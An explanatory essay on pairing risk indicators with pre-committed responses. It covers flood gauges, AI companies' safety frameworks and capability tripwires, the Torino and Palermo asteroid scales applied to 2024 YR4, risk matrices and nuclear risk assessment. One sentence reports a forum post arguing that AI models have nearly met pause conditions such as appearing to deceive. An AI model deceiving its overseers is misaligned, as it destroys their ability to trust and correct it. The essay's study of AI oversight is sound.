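# Risk Indicators with Pre-Committed Responses for Catastrophic Threats

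## What a risk indicator with a pre-committed response is

A risk indicator is a measurable variable that people watch because they expect it to change before, or along with, the risk of a given harm. A pre-committed response is an action that they specify and assign to a named person before the indicator reaches a chosen value. Flood authorities, banks, nuclear regulators and health agencies all pair the two in some form, and several artificial intelligence (AI) companies have done the same since 2023. The arrangement has other parts besides these two, and it can fail at any of them.

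### A river gauge

An invented town of 4,000 people lies on the low bank of a river, and the danger is a flood that comes over the embankment at night. The variable is the height of the water at a gauge upstream. A score is the value of an indicator on a defined scale, such as 4.2 metres at this gauge. (A score can also be a ranked category, like the levels astronomers give to asteroids that might hit the Earth.) In sixty years of records, the water at the gauge has reached 4.2 metres twenty times, and on four of those occasions the low streets flooded about eight hours later, so the town's engineer puts the probability of a flood at one in five. The council has made 4.2 metres its threshold, the value of an indicator at which a decision or action is due. The planned response is a five-hour evacuation in which six buses leave the depot, wardens knock on doors in eleven streets, and the school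 on the hill opens as a shelter. A duty officer named on a rota must give the order within thirty minutes of the reading.

With that threshold, the council has accepted that about four in five evacuations will be unnecessary. A threshold of 5 metres would lead to hardly any unnecessary evacuations, but the water would then be two hours away, and the buses could not finish evacuating people before it arrived.

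Each part is necessary. Without a definite danger, the town can't use the gauge's readings as a warning. Without a variable to measure, the warning depends on someone looking at the river and feeling uneasy. If the gauge has no scale, its keeper can only report that the river is "high", and an officer who heard the same word last March, when nothing happened, may ignore it. Without probabilities, the town cannot tell whether a reading of 4.2 metres justifies evacuating eleven streets, and will probably judge by the last flood anyone remembers.

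The threshold is easy to leave out because a scored risk already looks managed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades AI companies' safety documents, describes one company that scores its risks out of 64 before and after safeguards. The paper suggests setting a maximum for the second score in each area of risk. Without one, it is hard to say what the company must do at a score of 20 or 50.

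Without the evacuation plan, everyone drives to the one bridge when the alarm sounds. Even if everything else works, an officer with no duty to act may hesitate, worrying about who will be blamed if the streets stay dry.

### Risk, and the risks that are hard to handle

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, as most engineers do. The two are often multiplied. A one-in-five chance of a night flood that would kill 60 people if they stayed in bed comes to 0.2 × 60 = 12 expected deaths. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills 12,000 people also comes to 12. Many people would not consider these two risks equal, which is a good reason to state probability and severity separately as well as their product.

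The probability also needs a time period, since a one-in-five chance tonight is different from a one-in-five chance this century. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* includes the period in its definition, and it separates the hazard (the river) from the exposure and vulnerability of the people near it. The gauge measures only the hazard, so if the town puts a care home on the low bank, the risk rises but the reading doesn't change.

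Definitions of a catastrophic harm differ in how large the harm must be. The British government's National Risk Register sets the threshold at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of economic damage, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, sets a much lower threshold. It covers the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) gives no figure and instead describes consequences that are widespread, difficult to reverse and potentially a threat to humanity's long-term survival. The figure matters most in a statute, but the difficulty of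 reversal probably matters most in designing a warning system. A town that sets its flood threshold too high can lower it after the first bad flood, whereas a catastrophe may leave nobody able to correct the threshold.

A risk is novel when there are few or no past cases to count. The engineer based the figure of one in five on twenty high waters, but there are no past cases of a deliberately engineered pandemic or a catastrophe caused by an AI system. A threat's salience is how readily it comes to mind and holds attention, which need not match how likely it is. A flood that drowned a family in 1987 may stay salient in the town long after a new embankment has made a repeat improbable, while hardly anyone thinks about the corroding tank at the chemical store.

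A threat that is catastrophic, novel and highly salient makes every step in the chain harder. There are no past cases to count, so people have to estimate the probability by judgement. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, acknowledges that when developers put numbers on AI risks, the numbers often come from experts rather than historical data. Large stakes also make both kinds of error more harmful. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society open to serious harm. Strong feelings about the threat also distort people's judgement of everything else, an effect that psychologists have studied at length.

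A more basic difficulty, which the Frontier Model Forum observes, is that risks of this sort typically lack adequate warning signs before they appear in full. If this were true of every such risk, there would be nothing for an indicator to measure. The usual workaround is to monitor an earlier step instead of the harm, such as what an AI model can do. Qiao and colleagues (November 2026) take this approach. They judge that the conditions that could trigger an AI catastrophe are not well enough understood, but still recommend that capability thresholds, meaning levels of AI ability that call for stronger safeguards, be in place before a model is released.

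### Neighbouring ideas

An indicator measures present conditions, while a forecast estimates what will happen. A river level of 4.2 metres is a reading that somebody with a measuring pole can check tonight. "One chance in five of flooding by dawn" is a forecast, which the engineer builds from the reading and a belief about how the river behaves. The reading can be wrong because driftwood has jammed the float. Even if the reading is right, the forecast can be wrong because dredging downstream has changed how likely the river is to flood at 4.2 metres. Many useful indicators are never turned into forecasts. Bahrain's central bank, in the *Risk Management* part of its rulebook, suggests that banks watch employee turnover and system downtime as possible sources of operational risk, the risk of loss through their own staff, systems and procedures. A count of resignations may be worth a manager's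 attention even though it doesn't predict the date or size of a loss.

A tripwire is the specific observable event or test result that people agree to treat as showing that the indicator has reached its threshold. In the town, the tripwire is two successive readings of 4.2 metres or more in the gauge's automatic log, so that a single wave does not trigger the evacuation of eleven streets. The gap between threshold and tripwire is small for a river but can be large for AI, because an AI's abilities can't be measured directly. One candidate capability in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) is the ability to advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. Testing this directly would be irresponsible, so Karnofsky pairs it with a "limit eval", the hardest test that developers could run in principle. Here,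 the model would guide an amateur through the whole of a safe task of the same difficulty.

Karnofsky calls the ability a "tripwire", and usage varies. Keeping "threshold" for the ability and "tripwire" for the passed test is useful because we can then say that a model crossed the threshold before any tripwire went off, which is the failure that ought to worry people most.

A general intention to act is easier to write than a planned response and can look much the same on paper. The council might resolve to "take all appropriate measures" at high water. That is a plan only if a stranger could establish the next morning whether the town had carried it out. One company in the 2025 grading promised to restrict access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and to ensure "rigorous security protocols" when the model showed frontier capabilities. The graders saw some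 awareness of the if-then relationship and awarded 25 per cent on that criterion. They pointed out that the company had not defined "rigorous" or matched its security measures to particular levels of capability.

The officer will know more on the night than the council did in June, but will also be under more pressure, which is the main reason to settle the response in advance. An officer woken by an alarm at two in the morning may panic and order out the whole town, or may remember the last four false alarms and hope this is another. In a company the pressure is commercial. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls for developers to fix thresholds and safeguards before a model's final training run, partly because strong security takes a long time to build and partly because work done well ahead of release is less exposed to pressure from the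 release date. Writing the condition down also keeps the standard from drifting. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines the terms on which somebody in 2020 might have agreed to pause AI development, such as a model that appears to deceive. It argues that AI models have since met or nearly met all of them, and concludes that companies should pause. A reader who rejects that conclusion can still accept that a condition nobody wrote down in 2020 is easy to explain away later. The drawback of deciding early is that the rule may fit the actual night badly. A sensible plan therefore allows revision, although people can also use that as an excuse to ignore the rule.

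### The AI version and its ancestry

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Qiao and colleagues define the frontier by capability rather than by a fixed size or amount of computing power, so the boundary moves as the technology improves. Legal thresholds must be easier to check, so SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A capability evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do, such as a set of written questions on virology or a trial in which novices attempt a laboratory task with and without the model's help.

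A safety framework is a document that sets out an AI developer's thresholds for severe risks and the measures that go with them. Most consist largely of if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model has a certain ability, then certain safeguards must be in place. According to Bengio and colleagues, most frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour by the AI. Developers began writing them voluntarily, but California's SB 53 legally requires large frontier developers to publish them. The state enacted the law on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

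In the river analogy, the model's ability is the height of the water, the evaluation is the gauge and the safeguards are the buses. The analogy is imperfect because measuring the water more carefully doesn't raise it, while a model that fails a test may pass with different prompting, further training or extra tools. A low score is therefore weak evidence if the testers made little effort. Karnofsky's earlier primer for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), raises this problem and proposes that testers make a serious effort to get the best performance out of the model.

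Other fields used the parts of this chain before AI safety did. In the 1970s, nuclear safety engineers began to estimate the chance of a reactor accident by breaking it into steps and combining their probabilities. Campos and colleagues describe this method, which aviation also uses. Event trees trace an initial fault forward to its consequences, and fault trees trace a failure back to the paths that could lead to it. The term "key risk indicator" comes from banking. The Bahraini passage on these indicators, dated April 2008, recommends linking thresholds directly to them so that the bank can act on what they show. AI safety frameworks followed in late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework, and the research organisation METR published a primer on the idea. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that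 published or updated such a framework in 2025.

Sources disagree about how much AI companies took from older industries. The Frontier Model Forum describes the frameworks as drawing on practice in nuclear energy, finance and national security. Campos and colleagues compared the early frameworks with established practice and found that they generally neither built on the risk-management literature nor referred to it. The critics have the stronger case on numbers, at least, since Bengio and colleagues report that the frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds of aviation and nuclear power. Developers can reply that AI is too new and too general in its uses for such figures. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises a meeting during the 2025 AI Action Summit where aviation and nuclear specialists heard that argument. The objection raised there was that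 nuclear power had also been new when people in that industry started to discuss thresholds.

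## Turning a threat into a score

Asteroid warning is younger than nuclear power, and nobody has yet predicted an impact that went on to destroy a town. Astronomers still give each threatening asteroid a number. Their task is in one way easier than that of AI developers, because asteroids obey known laws of motion. Astronomers can work out which orbits fit their telescope observations, and the impact probability is the share of those orbits that hit the Earth. They then combine this probability with the size of the possible explosion in a form that other people can use, with one scale for the public and another for specialists.

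### The Torino scale

The International Astronomical Union adopted the Torino scale in 1999. It rates the threat from an asteroid in whole numbers from 0 to 10, based on the probability of impact and the energy the impact would release. Astronomers state this energy in megatons, and one megaton is the energy released by exploding a million tonnes of TNT. They find the asteroid's level by plotting the two values on a chart that has a region for each level.

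*Torino Scale*, a page from NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies (CNEOS), describes each level. Level 0 covers objects that will almost certainly miss or are too small to matter. Level 1 is a routine discovery, and level 2 is a somewhat close pass that deserves astronomers' attention but not the public's. Levels 3 and 4 both require at least a 1 per cent chance of a collision, which would cause local destruction at level 3 and regional devastation at level 4. At levels 5 to 7, the threat is serious but still uncertain. At levels 8 to 10, the collision is certain, and the damage ranges from local destruction to a global climatic catastrophe.

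The time remaining does not affect the level, but the wording for some levels mentions it. At level 3, officials should pay attention if the encounter is less than ten years away. At level 6, governments may need contingency plans if it is less than thirty years away. *Impact risk scale revised* (Adler, 2005) reported that astronomers had toned down the wording after five years of controversial warnings about unlikely impacts.

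Specialists found the scale too coarse for their work. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, pointed out that it gives the same level to an impact in 90 days and an impact in 90 years. Two nearly identical threats can fall on opposite sides of a boundary, and an impact of less than one megaton scores zero however likely it is. They thought these features made the scale better for a wide audience. They proposed another scale for professionals and named it after Palermo, where the first asteroid was discovered.

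### The Palermo scale

The Palermo scale compares a particular threat with the ordinary risk from all asteroids and comets over the same period:

PS = log10( P / (f × T) ), where f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8) per year

P is the probability of the impact, T is the number of years until it might happen, and E is its energy in megatons. The background frequency, f, is the average number of impacts per year with at least that much energy. Multiplying f by T gives the expected number of such impacts in those T years. The fraction inside the brackets therefore compares the threat with the background, and the logarithm compresses the huge range of possible values. A score of 0 means the threat equals the background, −2 means it is one hundredth of the background, and +2 means it is a hundred times the background.

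In early 2025 an asteroid called 2024 YR4 had a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. Its energy would be half its mass times the square of its speed. Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA, gives a January estimate of 56 metres for its diameter and an impact speed of 17 kilometres per second. At the standard density that Chesley and colleagues use, 2.6 grams per cubic centimetre, it would weigh about 240,000 tonnes and release about 8 megatons. The probability peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February 2025, with 7.84 years to go. The calculation is then:

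- f = 0.03 × 8^(−0.8) = 0.00568 per year, or one impact in about 176 years
- f × T = 0.00568 × 7.84 = 0.0446
- P / (f × T) = 0.031 / 0.0446 = 0.696
- PS = log10(0.696) = −0.16

NASA's published peak was about −0.18. Rounding can explain the gap, since a probability of 3.07 per cent and an energy of 7.6 megatons give −0.18. The European Space Agency (ESA) calculated a lower peak probability of 2.8 per cent, for which the formula gives −0.20, the peak reported in its NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter March 2025* (2025). On any of these figures, the most alarming asteroid in twenty years was somewhat less of a threat than undiscovered asteroids.

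Uncertainty about the asteroid's size matters more than the rounding. Astronomers knew only that 2024 YR4 was between 40 and 90 metres across, and energy rises with the cube of the diameter. At the same density and speed, a 40-metre object would release 3 megatons and a 90-metre one 34. The Palermo value at the peak could therefore have been anything from about −0.5 to +0.35, a range that a score with two decimal places doesn't show.

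ESA's newsletter also lists the highest values that any asteroid has reached. The top five are:

| Asteroid | Possible impact | Peak Palermo value | Torino level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99942 Apophis | 2029 | +1.07 | 4 |
| 2002 NT7 | 2019 | +0.18 | 1 |
| 1950 DA | 2880 | +0.17 | not defined |
| 2024 YR4 | 2032 | −0.20 | 3 |
| 2004 VD17 | 2102 | −0.23 | 2 |

The two scales rank these objects differently. 2002 NT7 outranks 2024 YR4 on the Palermo scale but is two levels lower on the Torino scale, because its impact would have been enormous but was extremely unlikely. 1950 DA has no Torino level because that scale covers only impacts within the next hundred years.

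### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed the Earth at 2.2 times the distance of the Moon. Three centres calculate impact probabilities separately: CNEOS in California, ESA's centre near Rome, and an Italian service called NEODyS. They soon calculated a chance of about 0.05 per cent that the asteroid would hit the Earth in 2032. Further observations usually shrink such a figure within days, but this one grew. By mid-January Davide Farnocchia of CNEOS estimated a 70 per cent chance that the figure would pass 1 per cent. It did on 27 January, and the asteroid moved from level 1 to level 3 on the Torino scale.

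One per cent was also the level at which two international bodies had agreed to act. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links observatories and space institutions, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies. Their thresholds appear in SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018):

| Action | Probability | Size | Time to impact |
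|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | over 1% | over 10 m | any |
| Preparations begin on the ground | over 10% | over 20 m | within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning possible space missions | over 1% | over 50 m | within 50 years |

On 29 January IAWN sent the notification that the table required, its first outside an exercise. It gave a probability of 1.3 per cent, and the United Nations passed it on to member states the next day. According to IAWN's *20th Steering Committee Meeting* (2025), the network decided on 4 February to write again if the probability rose above 10 per cent, fell below 1 per cent, or was still above 1 per cent when the asteroid faded from view in about April.

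SMPAG had more discretion and was not strictly obliged to act. Under the criteria, it "should start" planning, and the asteroid was probably, but not certainly, more than 50 metres across. SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) records that the agencies considered the threshold and concluded it was too early for immediate action. Borzych explains that the thresholds are recommendations rather than orders, and that the agencies expected to lose little time by waiting for the spring observations.

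The decision to wait looks reasonable because the probability could change quickly, but a delay of several months left less time to prepare a spacecraft. NASA engineers later worked out that a reconnaissance mission could in theory have launched in December 2025 and reached the asteroid in February 2027. Brent Barbee, who led that analysis, judged that nobody could currently prepare such a mission so quickly.

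The probability kept rising for another three weeks because better observations narrowed the range of places where the asteroid could pass, and the Earth was still within that range. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross the Earth's path somewhere on a line 1,200,000 kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth takes up 12,000 kilometres of the line, so the probability of impact is 1 per cent. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the probability rises to 3 per cent, although the asteroid has not changed course.

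The next observations shorten the line to 100,000 kilometres. The Earth has roughly a one in four chance of still being on it, which would raise the probability of impact to 12 per cent. If not, the probability would fall to zero. A quarter of 12 per cent is 3 per cent, so the earlier figure already accounted for both outcomes. A rise from 1 to 3 per cent reflects new evidence, but it is no reason to expect another rise.

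The actual forecasts followed the same pattern. Farnocchia (2025), in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, told the February meeting that the probability would most likely drop below 0.1 per cent but could climb above 20 per cent. The probability peaked two weeks later. Observations with the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved it the following day, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025), and by 20 February it was below 1 per cent. IAWN (2025) sent the all-clear on 24 February, when the probability was 0.004 per cent, or about one in 26,000.

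As the asteroid faded in the spring of 2025, it still had a 4.3 per cent chance of hitting the Moon on the same day in 2032. A lunar impact would not harm anyone on the ground, but *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) examined how debris from the crater could reach space near the Earth. Ground-based telescopes would not see the asteroid again until 2028. *2024 YR4* (2026) argued that this would be too late to prepare a mission to redirect it.

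Observations from the James Webb Space Telescope settled the matter two years earlier than that. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) used images from 18 and 26 February 2026, which show the faintest near-Earth object yet detected. The paper's figures are enough to reconstruct the old probability of impact. Before the new images, the best estimate of the asteroid's position along one coordinate was −269,000 kilometres, with a standard deviation (a measure of the likely error) of 23,000 kilometres. The asteroid would hit the Moon if the true value lay between −260,500 and −257,870 kilometres. Assuming a bell curve, the probability of that was about 4.2 per cent.

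The new estimate was −280,610 kilometres with a standard deviation of 720, which puts the nearest edge of the band 28 standard deviations away. The asteroid should pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre. NASA (2026) explained that astronomers now knew the asteroid's path more precisely and that the path itself had not shifted. The same data ruled out any impact with the Earth for the next hundred years.

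### Scores that only rank

On an ordinal scale, numbers show only the order of items. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because second place may be a second or an hour behind first. A ratio scale has equal units and a true zero, so 8 megatons is twice as much as 4. The psychologist S. S. Stevens drew this distinction in 1946, and it determines what arithmetic a score allows. Probabilities and expected deaths are on ratio scales. Torino levels are ordinal, so level 4 is worse than level 2 but not necessarily twice as bad.

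The Palermo scale lies between the two. Each one-unit step multiplies the underlying ratio by ten, so the 1.27 gap between Apophis and 2024 YR4 means Apophis was about 19 times as threatening relative to the background. Doubling a Palermo value, however, does not correspond to any fixed change in that ratio. Similarly, if the AI company that scores its risks out of 64 gets that score by multiplying ranked categories, a fall from 40 to 20 does not show that the risk has halved.

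Many organisations rank their risks with a risk matrix, a grid with probability bands along one side and severity bands along the other. Suppose the town on the river ranks a probability below 1 per cent as 1, from 1 to 10 per cent as 2, and anything higher as 3. It ranks fewer than 10 deaths as 1, from 10 to 100 as 2, and more than 100 as 3. The score is the product of the two ranks.

| Risk | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Matrix score |
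|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire at the chemical store | 1.1% | 110 | 1.2 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Failure of the dam | 9.9% | 99 | 9.8 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

The matrix ranks the fire first, although the dam has eight times as many expected deaths. This happens because the fire is just above the lower edge of both its bands, the dam is just below the upper edge of both its bands, and the score doesn't reflect where a threat falls within a band.

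In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a typical matrix may compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards correctly and unambiguously. Careful colouring helps only a little. If every red risk must be larger than every green one, no red cell can share an edge with a green cell, because two risks on either side of that edge could be almost identical.

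The worst case arises when more severe events are also rarer, as catastrophes tend to be. In Cox's example, probability and severity each run from 0 to 1 and are split at 0.5. A risk is "low" if both values are under 0.5 and "medium" if only one is. Suppose the two values add up to 0.75. A risk with a probability of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 rates as medium, though multiplying them gives only 0.09, while a risk with values of 0.4 and 0.35 rates as low and has a product of 0.14. Every medium risk on this line is smaller than every low one, so a manager would do better choosing between them at random than following the ratings.

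The Torino chart is also a grid of this kind, with irregular cells, and it can produce similar reversals. In 1998 the asteroid 1997 XF11 had about a 1 in 50,000 chance of hitting the Earth in 2040 and was rated level 1. Chesley and colleagues multiply probability by energy to get an "expected energy", which was 4.9 megatons for this event. The same calculation gives 0.25 megatons for 2024 YR4 at its peak, when it was rated level 3. 1997 XF11 therefore had the lower rating despite having about twenty times the expected energy.

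Whether that is a mistake depends on what the score is for. A 3 per cent chance of losing a city within eight years probably deserves more official attention than a tiny chance of something far larger in four decades, and the Palermo scale also ranks 2024 YR4 higher. A matrix is also quick to use and makes people discuss probability and severity separately, but it should not be used to decide how to divide a budget.

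### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock's number has even less basis than a matrix score. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by researchers from the wartime atomic bomb project, has published the clock since 1947. Midnight stands for global catastrophe. A board of experts reviews the setting each year and now considers nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and new technologies such as AI. On 27 January 2026 it set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever and four seconds closer than the year before.

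The clock's seconds do not measure the size of the danger. In 1991 the clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight, twelve times the current 85 seconds, but the *Bulletin* does not suggest that the danger is now twelve times as great. No published rule converts warheads or temperatures into minutes, so a different board with the same facts could choose a different time. The artist Martyl Langsdorf chose the original setting of seven minutes and said that it looked good to her eye. The hands did not move during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, possibly the most dangerous fortnight of the nuclear age, and the next change, in 1963, was away from midnight.

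No government or agency has to do anything when the Doomsday Clock passes 100 seconds to midnight, or 90. The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the United States introduced in 2002 at least came with suggested precautions. The clock is a metaphor, and the *Bulletin* makes its detailed arguments and recommendations in the statement published with it. The clock has been very successful at getting attention, but it is a poor guide to how worried anyone should be, since a reader cannot tell what a move of four seconds means.

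### Four tests of a score

A good score has defined inputs, so that outsiders can check and challenge them. The Palermo formula meets this standard, and its background frequency is open to serious challenge. That frequency comes from an estimate published in 1994 and implies an impact of 8 megatons or more about every 176 years. Farnocchia's slides from February 2025 give an average interval of about 5,000 years for impacts of this size. With that figure, 2024 YR4 would have peaked at about +1.3, or twenty times the background risk, instead of slightly below the background. ESA's newsletter gives an interval of a few centuries, which is closer to the older figure. Keeping the 1994 estimate makes scores comparable across decades, but it leaves the meaning of a score of zero in doubt.

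Like the river gauge, both asteroid scales leave out the number of people in danger. Estimating casualties takes a separate model, such as the one NASA (2026) described for an impact exercise. It combines the area of damage with the local population.

Reproducibility means that separate teams with the same evidence arrive at about the same score. In December 2024 the three centres' probabilities for 2024 YR4 were within 20 per cent of one another, but two centres rated it Torino level 1 and CNEOS rated it level 0. On 21 January, CNEOS calculated 0.5 per cent, NEODyS 0.89 and ESA 0.99. The centres then compared their data and agreed that small differences were acceptable but that they should all cross 1 per cent at the same time. They kept their own methods, so the result was not simply negotiated, but their agreement on 27 January is weaker evidence than three isolated calculations would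 have been. At the peak their figures differed again, from 2.3 to 3.1 per cent, but this hardly mattered because all were well over the threshold. Key risk indicators for AI, such as a model's score on a test of dangerous skills, are likely to need similar cross-checking when a result is close to a threshold.

Differences between values should also mean something, at least to the people who allocate time and money. Chesley and colleagues used their continuous scale this way, suggesting that values from −5 to −3 should interest only the professionals who arrange observations, values above −2 merited moderate public interest, and a value above 0 might justify public concern.

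A score also needs to be linked to action, and even the asteroid system lacked some of these links. When 2024 YR4 reached Torino level 1, no automatic alert went to the astronomers who study what asteroids are made of. NASA's infrared telescope in Hawaii could have observed the asteroid until 2 January, but the astronomers there had not heard about it. NASA tested such an alert four months later, when another asteroid reached level 1. There was also no threshold for a possible impact on the Moon. The probability of one was 4.3 per cent, higher than it had ever been for the Earth, yet neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defence office had instructions to monitor impacts on the Moon. The observations that ruled out a lunar impact happened because a group of scientists applied for discretionary time on the Webb telescope.

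## Assigning a probability to something that has never happened

Astronomers could calculate the probability of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth from the laws of motion, but nobody has comparable equations for a reactor meltdown, an engineered pandemic or the misuse of an AI model. Analysts have to estimate those probabilities from related events that have happened, such as pump failures, or from expert judgement. Nuclear engineers ran into most of the difficulties with this decades before AI companies did.

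### What a clean record can show

A base rate is the number of past events divided by the number of chances they had to happen. The town's engineer used one to turn four floods in twenty high waters into a probability of one in five. The hard part is choosing which past cases are similar enough to count, and the method seems to be no help when there are no past events.

A record with no events does put an upper limit on the probability, though. If an event has a probability p in each of n trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. Statisticians therefore treat 3/n as a rough upper limit. According to the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, commercial reactors had run for some 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year counts as one) without melting their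 fuel. That record is consistent with any probability up to 3/200, or 1.5 per cent per reactor per year. With the 100 reactors that the country expected to have by 1980, that rate would mean three meltdowns every two years.

More trials lower the ceiling, and one way to get more is to include records from similar systems. By 1978 large commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years and naval reactors for about 2,000. The commercial record alone gives a ceiling of 1 per cent, and the two together give 0.13 per cent. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) questioned whether the naval experience applied. The ceiling therefore changes by a factor of nearly eight depending on whether naval reactors are judged similar enough to commercial ones to be counted.

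### Breaking an accident into steps

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of an accident that has never happened from the failure rates of parts, which fail often enough to leave records. An event tree branches at each safety system according to whether the system works, and analysts use a fault tree to calculate the chance that it fails. They multiply probabilities when several things must all fail and add them when any one failure is enough. Adding is nearly exact when the probabilities are small.

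Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, and either of two emergency pumps can then cool the core on its own. Each pump fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000, and the core melts by this route once in 10 million reactor-years. Now suppose both pumps draw power from one switchboard, which fails one time in 1,000. Cooling then fails about 11 times in 10,000, so a melt is about 11 times as likely. Engineers call the loss of both pumps to a shared fault a common-cause failure. An analyst who overlooked the switchboard would underestimate the risk even if every other number were right.

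Nobody knows a pump's failure rate exactly, so a computer picks a value for each part from its plausible range, works through the tree, and repeats this thousands of times. This Monte Carlo simulation yields a spread of values for the core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per reactor per year. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) explains that the reciprocal of this figure is meant to be the expected time between accidents. A frequency of 1 in 20,000 would therefore mean an expected 20,000 years between accidents for one reactor, but only fifty years across 400 such reactors.

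The method is weakest where the tree leaves something out. Lewis and colleagues noted that a real reactor has perhaps billions of paths from a first fault to a final outcome, so analysts have to choose a manageable number. Trees also treat each part as either working or failed, although valves sometimes only leak and fires vary in size.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its record

The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, wanted to convince the public that serious reactor accidents were very unlikely. Tom Wellock, the NRC's historian, recounts in *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) that some officials thought they could do this with fault trees, which NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed a three-year study with Saul Levine of the commission's staff. Engineers still call the resulting report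 by its number, WASH-1400.

Rasmussen's team put the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for 100 reactors. They gave the per-reactor figure an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in either direction, or from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. They expected most melts to kill nobody outside the plant. They calculated that the 100 reactors together had a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that would kill 1,000 or more people within a short time. In the executive summary, they noted that a meteor was equally likely to kill 1,000 people in an American population centre.

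After critics attacked these calculations, the NRC appointed a review group under Harold Lewis, a physicist. The group judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. Its members could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain that the stated range was too narrow, but could not say by how much. The study had pushed the figure up by often using pessimistic values out of regulatory habit and by giving no credit for operators who improvise during an accident, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Other choices had pushed the figure down, chiefly a weak treatment of common-cause failures and possibly incomplete trees. One member, Frank von Hippel, questioned whether the method could ever give high confidence that the chance of a melt was well below the ceiling set by experience.

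In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement in which the commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, however, which drew on earlier reviews by the industry's Electric Power Research Institute, argued that the results were probably too pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, they were off by a factor of less than 4.

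Two months after the NRC's statement, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted. WASH-1400 had listed small coolant leaks and operator error among the important contributors to risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and inspection priorities did not reflect this. The study's ranking of accidents was its most useful result, but most of the public argument had been about its estimate of the total risk.

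Later experience allows a rough check on the total. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events worldwide in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending on whether the three reactors that melted at Fukushima in 2011 count as one event or three. The observed rate is between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year, which is four to ten times the 1975 estimate of 1 in 20,000. If that estimate were correct, even 15,000 reactor-years would produce three or more events only about 4 per cent of the time.

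The comparison is a little unfair to Rasmussen's team, who studied American water-cooled reactors, not the Soviet design that exploded at Chernobyl. About 100 American reactors ran for about forty years, or 4,000 reactor-years, with one melt. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melt was about 18 per cent, so the American record alone cannot refute the estimate. Fukushima is stronger evidence of a flaw in the method, because a single tsunami knocked out the cooling of three reactors. The 1978 reviewers thought analysts could not yet quantify common-cause failures of this kind.

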